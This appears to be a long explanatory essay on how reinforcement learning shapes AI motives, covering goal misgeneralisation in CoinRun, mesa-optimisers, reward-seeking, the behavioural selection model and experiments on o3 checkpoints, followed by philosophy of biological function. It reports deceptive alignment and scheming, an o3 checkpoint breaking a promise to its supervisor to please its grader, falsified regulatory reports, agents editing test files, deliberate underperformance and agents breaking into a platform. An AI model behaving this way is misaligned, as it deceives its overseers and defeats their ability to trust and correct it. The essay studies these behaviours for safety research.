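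In that case, the starting point determines the outcome. The CoinRun agent probably learned to go right very early, since a network that presses buttons almost at random will collect some coins if it drifts rightwards, long before it can recognise one. By the time it could have learned what a coin looks like, it was already earning most of the available reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simplified mathematical model to study such effects, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead grows during training.

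A language model has already learned far more than a CoinRun agent when reinforcement learning begins. It can imitate people with many different motives, and fine-tuning has made some kinds of response much more common than others. The reward can affect only what the model tries, so if no attempt exploits a flaw in the tests, training can't strengthen that behavior, even if it would have scored highly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this point to motives as well as actions. The grader gives the same score to two attempts with identical code, even if one was written to fix the bug and the other to satisfy the tests, so training determines a model's motives even less than its actions.

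### An optimiser inside the network

Underdetermination explains why the learned goal can differ from the intended one, but it explains little about the form the learned goal takes. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) proposes one possible form. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and it may find a network that is itself an optimiser. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is not guaranteed to match the reward used in training.

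They expect this mainly because search can handle varied situations. A network that stores a response for every situation needs a lot of capacity and has no response to new situations, whereas a fairly short search procedure can work one out. Training on varied and difficult tasks might therefore favour networks that search, especially if training also tends to find compact solutions.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that is trained to clean a room but learns the objective of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. This objective makes it clean the floor in an ordinary room, but it may vacuum up the soil if the room has a pot plant. They also describe a more worrying case, *deceptive alignment*, in which an inner optimiser cares about what happens after training and understands that training would change its objective if it scored badly. It therefore has a reason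 to score well until training is over.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search and a separately represented objective. Evidence from inside networks is better for the search than for the objective. Bush and colleagues found routes represented inside their Sokoban network, but no component that represented the routes' purpose. But Leela's preference for a pawn capture over mate in one is hard to explain if that network was searching and comparing outcomes. Networks can apparently be very competent while meeting only part of the definition.

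### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes how, when an agent earns a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing the rubbish in front of it, so training strengthens something like "if there is rubbish in the middle of the visual field, reach out and grab it".

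Suppose the robot later learns that the button exists. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to do so again, but this alone gives it no motive to press it the first time. Its past rewards strengthened computations about rubbish, and these still determine what it does. Turner concludes that reward shapes an agent's thinking without necessarily becoming what the agent wants.

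This fits CoinRun well. Every successful run strengthened whatever computations the network was using to move right and jump. A computation that recognised the coin would have gained strength only if it was already affecting the agent's moves. On this account, the agent may have no single goal, only a collection of habits that together carry it to the end of a level.

The argument is weaker for systems that think about how they will be graded. A coding agent that reasons in writing may consider what the hidden tests are likely to check, write its code accordingly, and pass. The update then strengthens the reasoning about the tests, along with everything else that contributed to passing. Turner's mechanism can therefore produce an agent that seeks reward, but not every agent trained on reward must do so. Højmark and colleagues set out to measure how far this has happened in actual language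 models.

### The behavioural selection model

A third account, the 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, focuses less on mechanisms and more on which motives to expect. It treats an AI system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what the system does. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the system's actions across many contexts. Patterns gain influence if they lead to behaviour that causes training to strengthen them. The essay calls a pattern a *motivation* if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result.

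To predict whether a motivation to pursue X will spread during training, one can diagram the possible consequences of the system's actions, including the motivation's continued influence after the system's release. One then works out how far pursuing X brings about that influence. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can get one only by passing the tests, this motivation earns high reward and spreads. If it can edit the log file directly without changing the reward used in training, the edit doesn't help the motivation spread, and training may favor agents that spend their time on the tests.

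Pursuing the intended goal often earns less reward than pursuing another goal. Suppose 4 per cent of a coding agent's training problems contain a faulty test that a correct repair fails. An agent whose goal is working software earns 0.96 on average, while one whose goal is passing tests earns 1. If p is now the probability of acting on the intended goal, the gradient is −0.04p(1 − p), so training steadily lowers p. On the original CoinRun levels, by contrast, pursuing the intended goal did not reduce the reward.

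Developers can repair the tests, or they can use *inoculation prompting*, which means changing the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. For instance, they can tell the agent to make the tests pass even where the tests are wrong. An agent motivated to follow instructions then also earns a reward of 1, so it is no longer at a disadvantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions this technique as a reason to doubt that training will inevitably favour motives such as reward-seeking.

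Systems with very different motives can earn the maximum reward. A *reward-seeker* does whatever it believes the grader will reward. A *schemer* wants some later outcome, such as a world with more paperclips in fifty years, and does well in training so that it will have the influence to bring that outcome about after its release. A system may also have a *kludge* of narrow motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the grader when there are none, which together earn high reward without any overall aim.

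These systems might behave identically in training but differently afterwards. Suppose developers test them by openly offering a high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it expects the developers to train the tendency away before release. A schemer, which mainly wants to keep its influence, refuses because accepting would expose it. Once released, the schemer has a reason to gain power, whereas a kludge may keep behaving much as it did in training.

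Since reward doesn't determine which of these motives results, the model also needs an *implicit prior*, the essay's term for every influence on the outcome other than selection by behaviour. Pretraining is one such influence, and simplicity may be another, if a network can represent one general motive more compactly than many narrow ones. The essay also mentions a counting argument for schemers, which is that a huge number of different long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, while there are few ways of being a reward-seeker.

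The counting argument is the weakest part. As a reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected, we can't conclude anything from the number of possible goals until we know how likely a neural network is to learn each one. Far more possible policies wander around a CoinRun level than run to the end, but training does not produce wandering policies more often. The essay also places speed in the prior, which was questioned in the same discussion. If slow reasoning lowers a system's reward, speed is part of what selection acts on. For instance, with rewards discounted by γ = 0.99 per step, an agent that reaches the coin in 100 steps earns 0.366 and one that takes 101 earns 0.362, so a policy that saves one step by not looking for the coin has a small advantage.

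The model's author has since acknowledged a more serious omission, which is that a system able to reflect on its motives may change them. This could matter more than anything that happened during training. Motives may also change after release if copies of a system share memories or learn from one another, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection alone doesn't explain.

### Telling the accounts apart

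These accounts answer somewhat different questions, so more than one could be right about the same system. Hubinger and colleagues describe a structure that training might produce, Turner describes what a reward does to a network, and the behavioural selection model predicts which motives gain influence. The selection model uses "motivation" to predict behaviour without specifying how a network stores it, so it is close to Dennett's view. Hubinger and colleagues are closer to the realists because they require the system to represent its objective.

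The accounts lead to different expectations about how a system will handle new situations. For example, a CoinRun level might have a high wall near the right-hand end that the agent can get past only by first going a long way left. An inner optimiser whose objective is to reach the end should take the detour if its search extends that far. An agent made up of habits would probably keep jumping at the wall, unless its training had included similar detours. The behavioural selection model is compatible with both results, and we can use it to predict which is more likely only if we know how varied the training levels were and what was easy for the network to learn. Without that information, it is more a way of organising hypotheses than a theory that an experiment could refute.

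### Measuring what spreads

The gradient for the coin also gives a general formula for the pressure on a trait. Let p be the share of attempts that show the trait, and let A be the average amount by which those attempts beat the overall average. Then

pressure on the trait = p × A.

In the CoinRun example at p = 0.5, attempts that reach the coin earn 1 and the overall average is 0.975, so A is 0.025 and the product is 0.0125, as before. The same formula works for a trait such as writing a plan before coding. If 30 per cent of attempts include a plan, and these score 0.6 while the others score 0.5, the overall average is 0.53 and the pressure is 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021. Planning could spread even if it doesn't raise the score itself, because attempts that include a plan may also include more careful testing.

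Biologists use a similar formula, the replicator equation, to describe how types spread through a population. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a version of it to language models. The researchers measured how common each behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning and how much advantage the reward gave it. They fitted a single learning constant to one training run and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. How common a behaviour was at the start helped predict the results, but many behaviours became much more or less common during reinforcement learning, and adding the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate. They also used the equation to forecast how often a model would misbehave in ways its grader could detect.

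Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents *trait selection decomposition*, a more general framework for measuring each of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Discussion of why models acquire misaligned traits relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and van der Weij and colleagues want the framework to provide common ground for testing them. They checked it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

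One such argument, which *Physics of RL* presents as a hypothesis, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, divided equally among different kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 updates if there are 1,000 kinds. A strategy that helps with every task gets all 10,000 in both cases. The paper supports the hypothesis with a toy model in which a system either reasons about reward or follows specific habits that happen to earn it. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning takes over once training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of such reasoning increases the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

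This argument supports general strategies, of which reward-seeking is only one. Following the instructions is also a strategy that applies to every task, and it earns just as much reward if the rewards match the instructions. Redwood Research makes the related point that reward-seeking has no special status among motives that aim at being selected. Variety is therefore most likely to favour reward-seeking over following instructions when the graders are faulty in many different ways, because an agent that works out what each grader rewards can then exploit every fault.

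The word "selection" can also mislead, because different selection processes favour different behaviour. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a population of identical agents that either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the rest. Agents that chose the rewarded action produce copies, and the others produce none. If all agents choose the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct, although each agent then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

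Ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce this mixture. The task earns 0.8 on average and conduct 0.2, so the gradient towards the task is 0.6p(1 − p), and training would push the agent to choose the task every time. The mixture does best only because all the copies face the same conditions and a wrong choice is fatal. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks do not establish that the same process operates in deployed language models. But their example shows that to predict which behaviour will spread, we need to know both the rewards and how success leads to more of the same behaviour.

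### Means learned as ends

The dust-collecting robot learned to pursue something its designers valued only as a step towards a clean room, even though they had rewarded the right thing. The reward itself can contain the same mistake when engineers reward intermediate steps. They often do this because an agent that earns nothing until it finishes a long task may take a very long time to learn, and a few points for each useful step give it something to learn from earlier.

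Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use an example with three states to show how badly this can go wrong. The example can be retold with a mouse. The mouse starts in a large field, where it earns nothing. On each step that it searches, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding a tunnel. The tunnel is unpleasant, so the mouse loses 1 point per step there, but it leads to a piece of cheese worth 100 points. After eating the cheese, the mouse is back in the field. In the field and in the tunnel, it can choose to move on or to stay.

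The best policy is always to move on. A full round then takes 102 steps on average (100 in the field, one in the tunnel and one at the cheese) and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. An engineer who wants the mouse to learn faster might give it 5 points for each step in the tunnel. Moving on would then earn 105 points per round, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the tunnel forever would earn 5 per step. A mouse that maximises the new reward therefore never reaches the cheese. By the original reward it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

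The bonus was small compared with the cheese, but it did so much damage because the mouse can collect it on every step, while the cheese comes at most once in about a hundred steps. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this mistake when the valuable state is hard to revisit and some state on the way to it is easy to stay in but has little or negative value of its own.

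They also prove a more general result for their example. Let r be the true reward and V the *value* of each state, which is the reward that an ideal agent could expect from there onwards, measured against its long-run average. A faulty reward r̂ mixes the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale or a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V.

As long as β stays above some fixed amount, however small, the best policy for r̂ is to stay in the tunnel once the cheese is valuable enough and the tunnel is hard enough to find. The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real rewards to mix ends and means in less tidy ways.

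An engineer who adds a bonus by hand can avoid this problem by rewarding progress instead of position. If the mouse gains 5 points on entering the tunnel and loses 5 on leaving it, the two cancel out over a full round, and the mouse gains nothing extra by staying in the tunnel. The same precaution applies to a coding agent that gets credit for reproducing a bug. If it gets the credit every time, it can score higher by reproducing the bug repeatedly than by fixing it.

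This precaution is harder to take when a network learns the reward from people's choices, as in preference tuning, because nobody adds the bonus deliberately. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true may cook her more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

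The standard method of learning a reward from people's choices assumes that they compare only the rewards in the options they see. People usually also consider where each option leads. If they do so when comparing two single steps from the same starting point, the probability that they choose the first depends on the difference in *value* between the two states that follow. The method treats this as a difference in *reward*. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, then with enough comparisons the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant.

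For the mouse, this would give the field a reward of 0, the tunnel about 97 and the cheese about 99. These numbers match how glad its owner would be to see it in each place, since a mouse in the tunnel is one step from the cheese. But a mouse trained to maximise them would stay in the tunnel, where it gets about 97 on every step, because after reaching the cheese it would have to search the field again. If people compare longer sequences of steps, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, which can still keep the mouse in the tunnel in this environment.

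## Experiments on whether models pursue the task or the reward

The owner of a mouse that stays in the tunnel can see that it never reaches the cheese. It is harder to detect that a coding agent has learned to pursue high scores instead of working software, because both aims lead to the same repairs as long as the tests are sound.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model acts to gain approval, its behaviour should change with its beliefs about what earns approval.

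### Terminal and instrumental reward-seeking

*Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model in training or on a test, or a monitor that watches it after release. A model can earn high reward without being reward-seeking. For example, a CoinRun agent that runs to the right earns plenty of reward without representing a grader.

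Reward-seeking also differs from *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A model may reward hack out of habit, for example by skipping difficult tests, without considering who marks them. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it believes its grader rewards honest work. A model can also be a reward-seeker on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

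A *terminal* reward-seeker pursues approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one pursues it as a means to something else, as a schemer does. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, because both do what they believe the grader rewards whenever one is present.

### What models write about their graders

Some models write openly about pleasing a grader. In one test, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved late in training reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts and aimed their final action at pleasing the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*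 (2026) concluded that the main goal of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to be understanding how their scorer worked.

A model's written reasoning is still a poor measure of whether it is pursuing the task or the reward. The figures for o3 suggest that the model sometimes acted on the grader's preference without mentioning it, and a model may also write about its grader and then ignore it.

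Stating the grader's preference in the prompt and watching what the model does is also unreliable, because capable models recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Another model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so a choice in the user's favour can also be reward-seeking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

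To avoid this, the researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They trained a model to predict the text of invented memos, news articles and style guides written as though some claim were true. The model learns the claim much as it learned facts in pretraining, and the claim never appears in the prompt. The documents describe only what various parties prefer, not AI systems acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

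The preferences concerned three Python coding choices with no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension", put text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or let the program fail. The preferences were attributed to the grader, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

Teaching one preference at a time did not work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. The researchers therefore always taught two opposing preferences together. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, while another copy learned the reverse. Each copy trained on 9,200 documents, half for each party, and then both did the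 same programming tasks.

Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs that have feature f when the grader G supposedly prefers f and the rival party D prefers the opposite. The measure is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

If 70 per cent of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 40 per cent of the second's do, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A rate near 0 or 100 per cent can move only slightly closer to that limit, so Højmark and colleagues usually replace each rate with its log-odds.

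A simple model helps to show what the gap measures. Suppose the log-odds of writing a comprehension are b + w_G g + w_D d. Here b is the model's ordinary habit, w_G and w_D are the weights it gives to the two parties, and g and d are +1 or −1 depending on whether each party prefers comprehensions. The gap in log-odds is then

(b + w_G − w_D) − (b − w_G + w_D) = 2(w_G − w_D).

Any existing habit of using comprehensions cancels out. But the gap is a difference between two weights, so it can grow because the grader has gained influence or because the rival has lost some.

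### Checks on models with a known bias

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. This is plausible, since its gaps had moved towards users, but it leaves the method's clearest failure without an independent explanation.

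These versions had learned by imitating a fairly small set of examples, which may have given them only superficial preferences. Two models that Redwood Research trained on programming tasks with reinforcement learning provide a better check. They had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's separate impression was that this kind of training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi.

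The invented documents never mention editing test files. A narrow habit of editing them would not explain why a model switches between loops and comprehensions depending on which it believes the grader likes.

### Breaking a promise to finish the job

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In their Broken Promises task, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a program, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then finish only by breaking its promise.

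One copy of each o3 checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. They broke the promise at the following rates, from about 300 attempts each:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
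|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise more often when the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted commitments kept. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern, and one that only wanted to finish its work would have broken the promise often in both conditions. In one attempt, the model reasoned that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure but that the unit tests would fail if it gave up, and it decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway. On a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap between conditions was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

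The rates are harder to interpret than the gaps between them. At the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, in which case neither 40 nor 24 per cent shows how the checkpoint would ordinarily behave. The late checkpoint's rate of 87 per cent was close to its original level. It may already have assumed that its grader rewarded finishing, in which case the documents added no new information.

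### The trend during o3's training

For the neutral choices of coding style, the team examined four checkpoints from the same o3 run. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. The copies worked through 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of these involved a dilemma, such as whether to falsify an airworthiness report for an airline, but the team scored only the style of the code.

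Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour rose against all three rivals between the early and late checkpoints, and the estimated probability of a rise rounds to 1.000 in each case. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. In the simple model above, this means that the grader's weight rose relative to the others. A fall in all three of the other weights would produce the same pattern, but one of those parties, a fictional EU law, presumably had little influence to begin with.

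The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and the Broken Promises task, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17. The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often in its reasoning, which could by itself have widened the gap. The overall rise remained when the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, but this check is weak because it kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten dilemma sets.

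All four checkpoints come from a single run that trained for capability and included no safety training, so the results are weak evidence of how the released o3 behaves. Most of the tasks were also short. There is less evidence on finished models. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for general use, already had a gap of 33 points. According to a system card passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026), Anthropic edited the activations of one of its recent models to suppress awareness of a grader. The edit lowered the model's reward and reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders reward, but Anthropic saw no serious increase in misconduct. Grader awareness can therefore affect a model's behavior without leading to misconduct as serious as breaking a promise.

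Fine-tuning can also change more than the intended belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by members of the same team, describes teaching Kimi K2.5 that if it scored too highly on a benchmark, its developers would remove the ability being tested. The aim was to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It sometimes underperformed because it had concluded that the ability had already been removed and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. Comparing two copies cancels out side effects they share, but not a misunderstanding that affects only one.

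### An attempt on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and found no such effect. Olmo 3 suits this kind of test because Ai2 published the record of its training along with the models (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

One explanation is that this training did not make Olmo a reward-seeker. Olmo's reinforcement learning came after imitation and preference tuning, whereas the o3 comparison follows one capability-focused run from early to late. The two runs could easily differ if reward-seeking spreads only when training is long and varied enough. Little or no measurable reward-seeking would not be unusual, since unmodified Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 2 points.

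The other explanation is that the documents did not work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. In their experience, a model could correctly answer direct questions about the grader's preferences but not recall them while writing code. Finding no gap is most informative when the same documents produce one in a version of the model deliberately trained to please its grader.

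Olmo's reinforcement learning did affect how the model responds to tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) reports that about three more weeks of this training roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version remarked that someone might be testing it. This is compatible with the null result, because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever marks it. The o3 results show that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but someone would need to repeat the experiment on more models to show that it usually does.

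### Rewarding good conduct

The o3 run rewarded capability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied the effect of also rewarding good conduct. They replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mix with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In a scientific conversation, for example, a good answer might separate what someone measured from what they assumed.

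The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Other people had built these evaluations or OpenAI already used them. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, and scores fell significantly on 3. In a stricter test, a model whose extra conversations were all about health still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

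Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's conduct well beyond the situations in which good conduct was rewarded. But the results do not show why the model behaves better. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty and so acts honestly whenever it suspects a test. The improvement on programming tasks is some evidence against the second explanation, since a model that expected an ordinary test suite would still have had a reason to cheat. It does not rule that explanation out, because a model can expect a different kind of grader in a safety evaluation.

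Researchers could use contrastive documents to teach one copy of the improved model that graders reward honesty while its developers want tasks finished at any cost, and another copy the reverse. If both copies stayed honest, their honesty would not depend on the grader's approval.

The improvement also varies between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on other models. They suggest that their training conversations were not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

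### Changing the value of approval

Before anyone changed its beliefs, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in most attempts. It could have done so from a habit of using the editing tool, a wish to finish the task or a wish for approval. The experiment separates these explanations much as Dickinson's instrumental criterion does, by testing whether an action depends on what it brings about. The documents changed which action would supposedly earn approval, and the checkpoint changed its action to match, which a fixed habit would not have done, since nobody had rewarded it for keeping promises in the meantime. The researchers could establish that the learned goal on that task included the grader's approval without finding where the network stores that goal.

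They have not tested Dickinson's goal criterion, because the documents did not make approval itself less valuable. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes an experiment that would come close to testing it. Researchers would teach a model that its graders have no power over anything it might want in the long run. An instrumental reward-seeker should then stop trying to please the graders, while a terminal one should continue. The team thinks current reward-seeking is probably terminal, but its results fit both forms.

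Instrumental reward-seeking requires a model to reason about how its present behaviour affects later training, and some models already do this. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided conduct that training could reinforce, and in others it considered the possible reinforcement and went ahead anyway. A model could reason this way without a hidden long-term aim, for example to avoid teaching its successors bad habits.

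## How organisms come to have purposes

The o3 checkpoints' interest in approval comes, however indirectly, from people who chose an objective and ran a training procedure. Bacteria swim towards food and oak trees grow towards the light, though nobody chose an objective for them. Nahas points out that philosophers have long discussed the purposes of living things by comparing organisms with artefacts.

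### The watch and the tree

Immanuel Kant made the best-known comparison of this kind in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In a watch, one wheel moves another, and every wheel is there for the sake of the whole. But no wheel produces another wheel, and a watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or make new watches. Its parts and their arrangement come from outside it, from a watchmaker who had a plan. A watch has an *externally imposed purpose*, which comes from what its makers or users want.

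Kant's example of an organism is a tree. It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning what it takes from its surroundings into its own material. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree produces its leaves, and the leaves sustain the tree, which dies if repeatedly stripped of them. The parts of an organism are therefore both causes and effects of one another. If a tree has a purpose, it is a *purpose of its own*, one whose source lies in the system that has it.

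Kant thought that people have to judge organisms as though they had purposes in order to study them, but that this does not show that nature contains any purposes. The philosopher Lenny Moss asks whether recent work on the agency of organisms has gone beyond Kant's position.

### Teleonomy

By the 1950s biologists could explain, without invoking a designer, how organisms come to fit their surroundings, but many still avoided saying that organisms act for a purpose. Colin Pittendrigh complained in 1958 that other biologists would say a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay its eggs. He suggested the word "teleonomic" so that biologists could describe the journey as directed towards laying eggs without implying that eggs not yet laid had caused it.

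The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the word a narrower meaning, calling a process teleonomic only if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it to an end. The turtle's journey qualifies because its genes and nervous system supply such a program. Mayr put a falling stone in a separate class because it reaches the ground through the laws of physics alone, and the marble in the bowl belongs in that class too. Beni and Friston (2024) have revived his project of sorting kinds of teleology, but they sort by the "temporal thickness" of a system's internal model.

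Mayr's definition covers machines as well as organisms, because people can write programs too. He counted a clock that strikes the hour as goal-directed, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had denied that a clock has a goal. But the clock's program serves people who want to know the time. To tell whether a purpose is the system's own, we need to know where its program came from. Mayr attributed organisms' programs to natural selection.

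### Functions with a history

The philosopher Larry Wright wanted a definition of function that explains why we say the heart is *for* pumping blood. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) quotes his 1976 version: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood and making a thumping noise are both consequences of having a heart, but animals have hearts only because hearts pump blood.

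The definition is too broad. In an example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can fix it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so it meets the definition, but hardly anyone would say that the leak has a function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of that trait. On this *selected-effect* account, the leak has no function because it has no ancestors. The account also removes an apparent circularity in Wright's definition, because it explains a heart's existence by the pumping of earlier hearts rather than by its own pumping.

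Suppose that one animal in 1,000 inherits a heart that pumps better and thumps louder, and that these animals leave 1 per cent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of new hearts to old ones starts at 1/999 and grows by 1 per cent each generation, so the new hearts make up half the population after about 694 generations. The louder thump spreads as fast as the better pumping, but only pumping is the heart's function, because the new hearts would have spread without the louder thump but not without the better pumping.

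The account also explains how an organ can fail. A heart that quivers instead of beating still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts spread by pumping. We can therefore say it is failing to do what it is supposed to do. The same reasoning applies to behaviour, so the turtle's journey is for laying eggs if selection favoured the mechanism behind it because it led to egg-laying. But Mossio and colleagues object that, on this view, we learn nothing about what a heart is doing for the animal now when we attribute a function to it.

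### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a case that illustrates this objection. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy.

Davidson used the Swampman story to argue about thought and meaning, but it also tests theories of function. Swampman's heart pumps blood exactly as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors, so the selected-effect account implies that it has no function. The account also implies that if the heart started quivering the next day and Swampman died, the heart would not have malfunctioned.

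Millikan accepts this result. Her theory is about what functions are in the actual world, much as a chemist's theory is about what water is, and she does not expect it to match our intuitions about imaginary cases. That seems a fair defence for hearts, but it is less convincing for goals. If Swampman runs for a bus, he takes another street when the first is blocked and stops when he learns that the bus is cancelled. He would pass every behavioural test that Davidson would have passed, and a researcher who examined his brain would find the same states guiding his legs. History may explain why a system has its goals, or what its parts are supposed to do, but it is hard to see why a system without that history could not have goals.

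The selected-effect account can also apply outside biology, since it requires only things that vary and a process that keeps or copies some of them because of their effects. Millikan applies it to words and customs, and the philosopher Justin Garson has extended it to connections that compete within a single brain. However, the usual readings of the account rely on the view that natural selection is the only source of adaptation in evolution. *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama, 2025) describes how developmental biologists have challenged that view.

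### Parts that maintain one another

The *organisational account*, which goes back to Kant's example of a tree, holds that purposes arise in systems whose activity maintains the conditions of their own existence. Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana developed an early version in the 1970s, and Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later made it more precise.

Montévil and Mossio (2015) start from the notion of a constraint, something that channels a process without changing much while the process goes on. A blood vessel constrains the flow of blood, and one heartbeat leaves the vessel much as it was. Over months, however, the vessel wears, and the body has to rebuild it with material that the blood delivers. They use the term *closure of constraints* for cases where constraints depend on one another and help to maintain one another.

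In simplified form, write A → B if constraint A helps to produce or maintain constraint B. A set of constraints is closed if every member has at least one arrow coming in from another member and at least one going out to another member. In a cell, for example:

membrane → enzymes → membrane, and DNA → enzymes → DNA.

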